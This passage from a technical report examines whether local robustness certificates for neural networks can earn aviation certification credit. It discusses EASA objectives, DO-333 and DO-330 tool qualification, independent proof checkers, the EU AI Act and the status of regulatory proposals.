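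For local certificates, such a list could give the input, the perturbation set, the label and the smallest proven margin. The tolerance from IMP-01 can be the basis for τ only if it holds throughout each perturbation set. Comparing the two models on 10,000 test images shows how much they differ only at those images. To cover the inputs in between, a developer can have a verifier check whether the two models' outputs for the same input can ever differ by more than the tolerance. Alternatively, the developer can certify the inference model directly, which also provides evidence for IMP-09.

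Under IMP-07, the applicant assesses differences between the training platform and the platform used to verify the inference model, such as different mathematical libraries. EASA waives this objective if the applicant verifies all the model's properties with the inference model on the target platform. A verifier on a workstation analyses a description of the inference model, so a proof alone probably would not qualify for the exemption.

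EASA expects the conventional rules for airborne software to be largely sufficient for the code itself. It makes an exception for graphics processors and similar accelerators, which need new guidance because of features such as non-deterministic pipelining. If a processor adds numbers in a different order from one run to the next, the same image can produce slightly different scores, and τ has to cover all of them.

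Clause 7.4 of ISO/IEC 24029 Part 2 and the draft of Part 3 cover changes of arithmetic. In the draft, ISO/IEC (2025) recommend statistical methods to check that a new arithmetic or technology stack does not violate the thresholds from verification. The assessment must consider the change of arithmetic in each operator and any reordering of expressions. The draft is more specific than IMP-06 about the causes of error, but the statistical methods give weaker evidence. Jia and Rinard needed a targeted search near the decision boundary to find their contradictions, and random samples would probably miss most of them.

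### The precedent for credit from proofs

Aviation authorities already accept proofs about conventional software under DO-333 (2011), the *Formal Methods Supplement to DO-178C and DO-278A*, which EUROCAE publishes in Europe as ED-216. It allows an applicant to replace some reviews and tests with formal analysis if the notation has a precise mathematical meaning and the method is sound. The applicant must also justify the claim that the method is sound, and describe and justify every assumption behind the analysis.

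The code must also match the model. If engineers prove a property of the source code, they must show that the compiled code on the aircraft also has it, or analyse the compiled code itself. They must still run some tests on the target computer, because a proof about code does not cover faults in how the hardware and software work together.

| Demand in DO-333 | Counterpart for a local robustness certificate |
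|---|---|
| Precise notation | A formula that fixes the norm or box, the radius, the input scaling and the permitted output change |
| Sound method | An argument that covers the verifier's algorithm and its rounding |
| Justified assumptions | Evidence that the perturbation set contains the real disturbances, and that τ is large enough |
| Match between model and code | Evidence under IMP-06, or a certificate for the inference model |

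DO-333 was written for software with requirements that engineers can trace to the code. It can apply directly to the inference software, for instance to a proof that a routine multiplies matrices as the model description specifies. It is only a precedent for the trained weights, but it is still useful to an applicant, because an authority that has accepted proofs under DO-333's conditions will probably ask the same questions about a neural network.

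However, a local certificate would earn less credit than a proof that code meets a requirement, which normally covers every input the requirement allows. The certificate covers one perturbation set, so it can replace only the tests inside that set.

### Qualifying the verifier

DO-330 (2011), *Software Tool Qualification Considerations*, describes how an applicant shows that a software tool is dependable enough for its task. A tool needs qualification when it replaces, reduces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. DO-178C sets the tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1 (the strictest) to TQL-5, based on what the tool could do wrong and the assurance level of the airborne software.

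| Level of the airborne software | Tool could insert an error | Tool could miss an error, and its results also replace other activities | Tool could only miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

A neural-network verifier produces no airborne code, so it can miss an error but not introduce one. It would therefore need tool qualification level 5 (TQL-5) at levels C and D, the only ones EASA will initially accept for machine learning. For TQL-5, the applicant specifies what the tool must do in the project and shows by test that it does so in its working environment. The applicant does not need records of how the tool's developers built it, which matters because many verifiers come from universities.

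A model converter's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the converter would need TQL-3 at level C unless the applicant verifies that output. Evidence under IMP-06 could provide that verification.

Tests for a verifier need known answers, and queries like those of Troxell and colleagues could supply some. But their queries all concern true properties, so they mainly expose false counterexamples and timeouts. A developer can test for the dangerous error, a proof of a false property, by querying radii just above the exact one, such as 0.501 in the worked example. The test networks should have the same layer types and input scaling as the real network and be of similar size. Even then, a few thousand correct answers do not guarantee that the next proof is correct, so the applicant would still have to justify soundness as DO-333 requires.

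### Proofs that another program can check

The applicant can avoid much of this if the verifier outputs its proof and an independent program checks it. The verifier's output is then verified, and the qualification effort shifts to the checker.

The worked example shows why checking is easier than finding a proof. At radius 0.4, x1 is at least 0.6 and h2 is always active. The verifier splits the problem in two and supplies these equations:

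if x1 ≥ x2: m − 0.1 = 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 1·(x1 − 0.6)

if x1 < x2: m − 0.1 = 0.5·(x2 − x1) + 1·(x1 − 0.6)

No bracket can be negative in its own case, so m is at least 0.1 everywhere in the set. The checker only has to multiply out the brackets and confirm that the two cases cover all inputs. The verifier does the hard work of finding the split and the multipliers 0.5 and 1. For large networks, the proof is a tree of such cases with a list of multipliers at the end of each branch. Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a linear case is impossible. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) keeps all the numbers as exact fractions, so the checker makes no rounding errors.

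*Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) argues that verifying a mature verifier directly would be close to infeasible. It says that a useful checker must be much simpler than the verifier and must give strong guarantees. Existing checkers meet these conditions to different degrees. The one built into Marabou uses floating-point arithmetic, as *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes, so it can make rounding errors too.

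*PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) combines Marabou with a separate logic solver and writes the proofs in Alethe, a standard format for such solvers.

| Verifier | Proof format | Checker | Checker's arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou | Its own | Built into the verifier | Floating-point |
| NeuralSAT | Its own | A dedicated program | Floating-point |
| PICID | Alethe | Carcara, an independent program | Arbitrary precision |

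More than 99% of PICID's proofs passed the check. PICID returned one wrong result in the evaluation, and the proof file showed which steps could have caused it. When PICID can't produce valid multipliers for a case, it marks a "hole" in the proof and leaves that case to another solver. An applicant should not count a proof as valid while it has an open hole.

Carcara is much smaller than PICID, but nobody has formally verified it. Isac and colleagues know of only one formally verified checker for neural-network proofs, and it is limited to small networks because it does not support basic optimisations that verifiers use.

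Proofs also take memory and time. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) describes them as extremely large and removes the steps that a proof does not need, which adds 7% to 20% to the verifier's running time. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) explains that a verifier has to switch off some of its shortcuts while producing a proof. To address this, it proposes a two-part proof, in which one part shows that a simplified network has the property and the other shows that the simplification covers everything the original network can do. An applicant could use the same structure for IMP-06, with one proof for the trained model and another that bounds its difference from the inference model.

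A checked proof still leaves gaps that the applicant has to close. PICID handles only ReLU networks, and its proofs do not cover preprocessing, which translates the network and the property into equations. If preprocessing drops a layer or encodes the wrong radius, the checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. The proof is also about exact arithmetic, and the 0.1 in the two equations above is its only allowance for rounding error. It would therefore cover a flight computer with a τ of 0.01 but not the three-digit computer.

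## What weight regulators give these certificates

A proof checked by an independent program earns certification credit only if an aviation authority accepts it. As of September 2026, EASA had not adopted its proposed AI rules, so applicants in Europe still had to agree with EASA on the evidence for each project. The FAA works in much the same way in the United States.

### The special condition of 2022

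When the certification rules do not adequately cover a technology in a design, EASA can add a special condition that the applicant must meet for that project. EASA wrote one for machine learning after it received a proposal to embed a deep neural network in an aircraft system. *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (SC-AI-01) became final on 19 April 2022 and supplements two specifications for small aeroplanes. CS 23.2500 concerns whether equipment performs its intended function, and CS 23.2510 concerns how likely its failures may be.

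Under the special condition, the applicant "is requested to demonstrate compliance with each applicable objective" in the main chapter of Issue 01, EASA's 2021 concept paper. Although the paper is non-binding, its objectives therefore become conditions for approval where the special condition applies.

The condition contains no norm, radius or pass rate and does not mention formal methods. EASA ticked "No" in the box for an associated means of compliance. The applicant has to meet the objectives but can propose ways of showing this other than those EASA anticipates in the concept paper.

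The wording of Issue 01 slightly helps the case for certificates, because EASA wrote it before separating sensor noise from its sentence on formal methods. An applicant working under SC-AI-01 can therefore quote that wording when proposing certificates against sensor noise, but EASA would still have to accept the perturbation sets and the results.

EASA lists "pertinent guarantees on robustness and on absence of 'unintended function'" among the problems that the guidance should solve. The word "guarantees" alone does not show that EASA prefers proofs. A proof, unlike a test, gives a guarantee in the strict sense, but EASA also uses the word for statistical bounds that hold with a stated probability.

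EASA says it needed the special condition because the existing specifications did not adequately cover explainability and ethics. It does not give robustness as a reason, which suggests that it considered the two existing specifications a sufficient legal basis for robustness. If so, robustness evidence has to help show that the equipment works as intended and does not fail too often.

### The proposed rule

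The special condition is a temporary solution for single projects. The permanent rules will come from EASA's rulemaking task RMT.0742, which builds on Issue 02 of the concept paper. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the task's terms of reference, divides the work into four subtasks. The first proposes a general framework, the second develops generic acceptable means of compliance and guidance material, and the other two adapt the rules for individual aviation domains.

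NPA 2025-07, the first proposal, contains what EASA calls detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness. These are technical standards that EASA issues itself, like its certification specifications. The difference between a specification, an acceptable means of compliance and guidance material matters for certificates:

- A specification that named formal methods would in effect make proofs compulsory, including for networks that no verifier can handle.
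- An acceptable means of compliance that named them would give applicants a recognised route to credit and leave other routes open.
- Guidance material that named them would explain how to use proofs, without any commitment to accept them.

Applicants who want to use certificates therefore have the most to gain from the second option, especially for sensor noise, where Issue 02 does not name formal methods.

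EASA's public descriptions of the proposal are more general than the concept paper. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article for the aviation training industry, EASA says the framework includes processes for "verifying performance and robustness" and for monitoring a system in service. Organisations will have to define measurable performance indicators and detect deviations from them. Like the concept paper, the proposal limits criticality at first and excludes learning in operation. The regulatory affairs team at CAE, which makes flight simulators, describes the requirements as high-level and independent of any technology. A numerical radius would not suit such requirements, because the right value depends on the sensor and the function.

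Companies with a stake in the result helped prepare the text. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* names Amazon, Thales, CAE and Boeing as members of the rulemaking group, along with the FAA. Halldale expected the consultation to close in February 2026, but AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reports that comments closed in March. AVweb also reports that in September EASA's rulemaking system still showed the proposal as awaiting responses to those comments.

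The second proposal would apply the general framework to each aviation domain's rules. Bailey (2025) reported in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* that EASA would issue it in 2026, and EASA had not yet done so in September. Until EASA completes these steps, the special condition carries more legal weight in an individual project than the newer and longer proposal.

In a paper presented to Asian and Pacific aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA lists "robustness testing" among the evidence for AI assurance and suggests asking applicants how they verify that a model meets "generalisation and robustness properties". The paper does not mention formal methods or ISO/IEC 24029. This suggests that EASA does not regard proofs as part of the minimum an authority should ask for, but it does not mean that EASA rejects them, since the paper is a short introduction for authorities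 that may be new to the subject.

### The link to the EU AI Act

EASA wrote NPA 2025-07 in response to Chapter III, Section 2 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. Article 15 of that section requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to include measures against adversarial examples where appropriate. It sets no perturbation radius and allows developers to achieve robustness through redundancy, such as a backup system, so a developer could comply without proving anything about the network.

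Article 15 of the EU AI Act applies to aircraft only indirectly. Article 108 amends the EU's basic aviation safety law, Regulation (EU) 2018/1139, so that the Commission must take the requirements of Chapter III, Section 2, including Article 15, into account when it adopts aviation rules that concern AI safety components. An aircraft manufacturer will thus have to comply with aviation rules that reflect Article 15, and EASA will judge the evidence.

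Under the EU's AI Act, developers who follow a harmonised standard are presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. European standards bodies write these standards at the Commission's request, and the presumption takes effect once the Commission has listed the standard in the EU's *Official Journal*. The European adoption that BSI's notice proposes for ISO/IEC 24029-2 would not create that presumption by itself. Even a listing would help the developer of a face-recognition system more than an aircraft manufacturer, because the presumption works for requirements that the Act applies directly.

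The content of ISO/IEC 24029-2 also makes it a poor fit as a harmonised standard, because a developer can follow clause 5 without obtaining a favourable result. A harmonised standard would need a rule for deriving the perturbation set from the intended use, or for deciding when a result is good enough.

The EU Council gave final approval to changes to the Act in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the changes took effect on 27 July and moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The new dates may reduce the pressure to finish EASA's rules quickly, but they do not set a deadline for them.

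### The industry standard and the FAA

A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE has been preparing ED-324/ARP6983, a standard for machine learning in aviation, since 2019. Slides from August 2025 list two finished documents, a statement of concerns about existing certification methods and a taxonomy (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025). The draft standard was open for comment from 1 August to mid-September 2025 (EUROCAE, *Open Consultation for ED-324*, 2025). The slides give June 2026 as the target for publication, while EUROCAE's undated *WG-114* page gives 31 December 2026.

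ED-324 is to cover data management, model design, verification, implementation and certification, at first only for supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service. EUROCAE calls the draft a "process standard" in its consultation notice, meaning one that sets out which activities a developer must carry out and what records to keep. DO-178C, another process standard, does not specify how accurate a navigation program must be, because that figure comes from the system's requirements. If ED-324 follows this pattern, it can require a developer to analyse stability without specifying a radius or a verification method.

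Even once published, the standard would have no regulatory force until EASA and the FAA recognised it. EASA is closely involved in the work. A diagram in Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* shows the joint committee among the sources for EASA's AI guidance, along with the European and ISO/IEC committees on AI. ISO/IEC's concepts could therefore reach aviation through ED-324 or EASA's own texts, even if neither authority recognises ISO/IEC 24029-2 itself.

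The FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* sets out principles and plans but no means of compliance. It distinguishes AI that finishes learning before it enters service from AI that continues to learn in operation. The FAA intends to proceed step by step, starting with low-risk uses, and to rely on industry consensus standards where it can. That reliance makes ED-324/ARP6983 especially important in the United States. For now, the FAA uses an issue paper to settle what evidence a particular project needs, as it did with Collins.

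The FAA's seat in EASA's rulemaking group makes the two authorities less likely to take opposite positions on stability evidence, but it does not commit the FAA to accepting the evidence EASA accepts.

| Text | Position in 2026 | Relevance to certificates |
|---|---|---|
| SC-AI-01 | In force since 2022 for projects to which EASA applies it | Makes the objectives of Issue 01 binding, without naming a method or radius |
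| Concept paper, Issue 02 | Not binding; basis for the proposed rules | Names formal methods for adversarial inputs, but not for sensor noise |
| NPA 2025-07 | Awaiting EASA's responses to comments in September | General framework, which according to EASA includes verifying robustness |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Consultation ended on 12 August | Extends the guidance to more AI techniques and to advanced automation |
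| ED-324/ARP6983 | Publication targets in June and December | Process standard that needs recognition by the authorities |
| FAA roadmap | Plan, not a means of compliance | Points to industry standards |

### Systems on the way to approval

Guillaume Soudain, EASA's programme manager for AI, has said the agency is working on several AI certification projects. According to CAPA's *EASA opens consultation on artificial intelligence concept paper*, these include updating the special conditions for large aeroplanes. He also expected that EASA might certify an AI-based traffic detection system early in 2026, with a continuous safety assessment to support it in service. CAPA does not mention proofs in connection with the project.

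Collins' cruise-altitude recommender is not a clear precedent either, because the FAA could accept less evidence for a level D advisory function than it would need for a landing system.

Neither project therefore gives later applicants a public example of an authority granting credit for a local robustness certificate. The networks in the published runway and taxiing studies are research prototypes, and a proof about a prototype is not an approval. An authority may have accepted a certificate in an issue paper or certification review item, but authorities and applicants normally keep these documents confidential, so other applicants may never learn which radius it accepted or why.

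The kinds of systems that companies want to certify also affect how soon a precedent will appear. Waller lists eleven uses of AI in aviation, and at least five rely on computer vision, including detecting other aircraft, guiding a landing and finding debris on a runway. Verifiers can prove least about these systems. Conflict detection in air traffic control could be a better first case if the network receives a few well-defined quantities, such as positions and speeds.

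Most early approvals will probably be for systems that assist a human. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035. If he is right, a human will be able to question most AI outputs for some years, and authorities will have less reason to demand proofs. That could change with the systems in Proposed Issue 03, where EASA says the human end user may be somewhere else or not present at all.

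### The case for counting them

The main argument for certificates is that tests cannot rule out a failure between the inputs an engineer tried. Christensen and colleagues argue that statistical testing alone cannot satisfy EASA's objectives, because no finite test set can certify correct behaviour over a large input space. A certificate solves this problem inside its perturbation set. Suppose an engineer tests 1,000 runway images with 1,000 random noise patterns each, at a hundredth of a second per run. The million runs take just under three hours. Certifying the same images at 100 seconds each takes about 28 hours, but where the proofs succeed, no noise pattern within the radius can change the answer.

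ForMuLA is the most direct official support for this use of proofs, though only in general terms. EASA presents it as showing that formal methods can serve "a set of key certification objectives". Given the precedent of DO-333, it is reasonable to hope that EASA will go further and anticipate formal methods as a means of compliance.

Certificates also address regulators' concern about unintended behaviour. A certificate shows that the network's answer does not change anywhere inside the perturbation set, so it partly provides the guarantees EASA asks for on the absence of unintended function.

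A certificate also remains true if the probabilities of different inputs change during service, as long as the network stays the same. A statistical estimate depends on those probabilities, so engineers have to repeat it if conditions change. With a certificate, they instead have to ask how often the real disturbance stays within the set the certificate covers.

In the earlier example of a 1,024-pixel image, a certificate at a radius of five grey levels covers 99.9% of the noisy versions if the standard deviation of the noise is one level. If the camera ages and the standard deviation rises to 1.5 levels, the proof is still valid but covers about 42% of them. An airline could measure the camera's noise at regular intervals and replace the camera before the noise rises that far. This would fit EASA's proposal that organisations define measurable indicators and detect deviations, since the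 radius provides a clear limit for one of those indicators.

### Chosen sets and the safety assessment

The first objection is that the guarantee covers only a set of inputs that somebody chose. Durand and colleagues and Theau and Ducoffe both raise this objection against norm balls. Neither EASA nor ISO/IEC has resolved it by prescribing better sets.

If the applicant derives each width from the sensor, the objection becomes a reasonable demand for documentation. The objection is harder to answer for disturbances that nobody can write a formula for, such as dirt, glare or an unusual runway surface. Certificates cannot cover these, however good the documentation is.

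A regulator should also ask what happens to the aircraft if the output changes. EASA's paper for the Asian and Pacific authorities includes the question "How is the evidence linked to the safety assessment?" Certificates provide that link only if the applicant has derived the permitted output change from a hazard. The table compares several of the paper's questions with what certificates can contribute.

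| EASA's question, in short | Contribution of a certificate | Evidence needed in addition |
|---|---|---|
| Does the evidence cover normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions? | A proof around each example of a condition | Enough representative examples of each condition |
| How does the evidence relate to the safety assessment? | A proven limit on the output change | A derivation of the permitted change from the hazards |
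| Does the model perform its intended function? | None, unless the property specifies the right output | Test results or a specification of correct outputs |
| Does the model generalise? | None | A statistical bound on the error |
| Is the model robust? | A proof against the disturbances in the perturbation set | Evidence for weather, glare and other conditions outside the set |
| Can the operator detect data drift? | A limit on the disturbance that a monitor can check | The monitor and a procedure for reacting to it |

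### Failure rates

The second objection is that certificates do not show how often a system will fail. CS 23.2510, one of the specifications behind the special condition, requires failures with more severe effects to be less likely. For large aeroplanes, EASA's guidance allows a major failure, the category that corresponds to level C, at most about once in 100,000 flight hours. A developer would need about 300,000 flight hours without a failure, or 34 years of continuous flight, to demonstrate this rate with 95% confidence by operation alone.

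In the earlier example that combined accuracy and stability, the network's output could be wrong or lack a certificate for up to 2.5% of images in operation. At ten images a second, that is up to 90 million such images in 100,000 hours. The rest of the system would have to keep them from causing more than about one major failure in that time, and the certificates do not show whether it can.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) concludes that regulators should rely on statistical evidence. It proposes a statistical certification framework and presents formal verification as an early approach with serious limits. The statistical approach produces a probability, which is how safety engineers express acceptable risk, but it needs a representative sample, and a very large one for rare failures.

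Regulators do not demand a failure rate for conventional software. DO-178C does not allow applicants to treat a software level as a failure probability. Applicants instead show that they developed and checked the software with a rigour that matches the severity of a failure. By the same standard, a certificate is acceptable as one of several checks for errors, even if it does not produce a failure rate.

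Authorities accept conventional software without a failure rate partly because engineers have traced every piece of code to a requirement. Engineers cannot do this for a neural network's weights, so EASA asks for both a statistical bound on generalisation and evidence of stability, and treats neither as sufficient alone.

### Correct outputs and understanding

The third objection is that a certificate can prove that a wrong answer is stable. This is a serious problem when an applicant reports certificates separately from accuracy. If a network has 95% accuracy and a verifier certifies 95% of the test images, the share that is both correct and certified could be anywhere from 90%, if every wrong answer has a certificate, to 95%, if none does. Reporting both results for each image removes this uncertainty and takes no extra work.

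Including the correct answer in the property, as Cohen and colleagues do for runway detection, is better still. The proof then supports a claim about the intended function, which is what CS 23.2500 concerns. The objection therefore applies much less to these proofs than to the usual certificates, which show only that the label stays the same.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical uses if nobody can understand or track their processing and decisions. A certificate would not satisfy this demand, because it proves that a network's answer will not change within certain limits but does not explain why the network gave that answer. The association also wants authorities to hold AI to the same standards as other aircraft systems. Certificates can help with this, because they bring the evidence for a network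 closer to the kind that authorities already accept for software.

### Large networks and access to the weights

*Bounding the Black Box* also makes two practical objections, the first being that formal verification is intractable for networks with more than a few thousand neurons. This is too pessimistic for local properties. Elboher and colleagues certified most of their images against changes in brightness but far fewer against noise on the whole image, and Kouvaros and colleagues found the same pattern in a much larger network. A regulator should therefore not reject or demand proofs because of network size alone.

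Christensen and colleagues consider exact verification practical for bounded local regions, but not for showing that a large network follows a whole policy correctly. That supports giving certificates partial credit for disturbances inside the perturbation sets and using other evidence for the rest of the operating domain.

The other practical objection is that a verifier needs the network's architecture and weights. A manufacturer that buys a component may not have them, because the supplier may regard the weights as a trade secret. The supplier could then run the verifier and deliver the results, but the manufacturer could not repeat the analysis. A proof file does not solve the problem, since a checker also needs the weights to confirm that the proof concerns the right network.

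EASA's paper suggests that authorities decide which documents and audit access they need, and "what may need independent assessment". An outside assessor could check the supplier's proofs under a confidentiality agreement and confirm that the component uses the certified weights. This would cost more than accepting the supplier's test report, and the manufacturer would have to get the right to this audit before signing the purchase contract.
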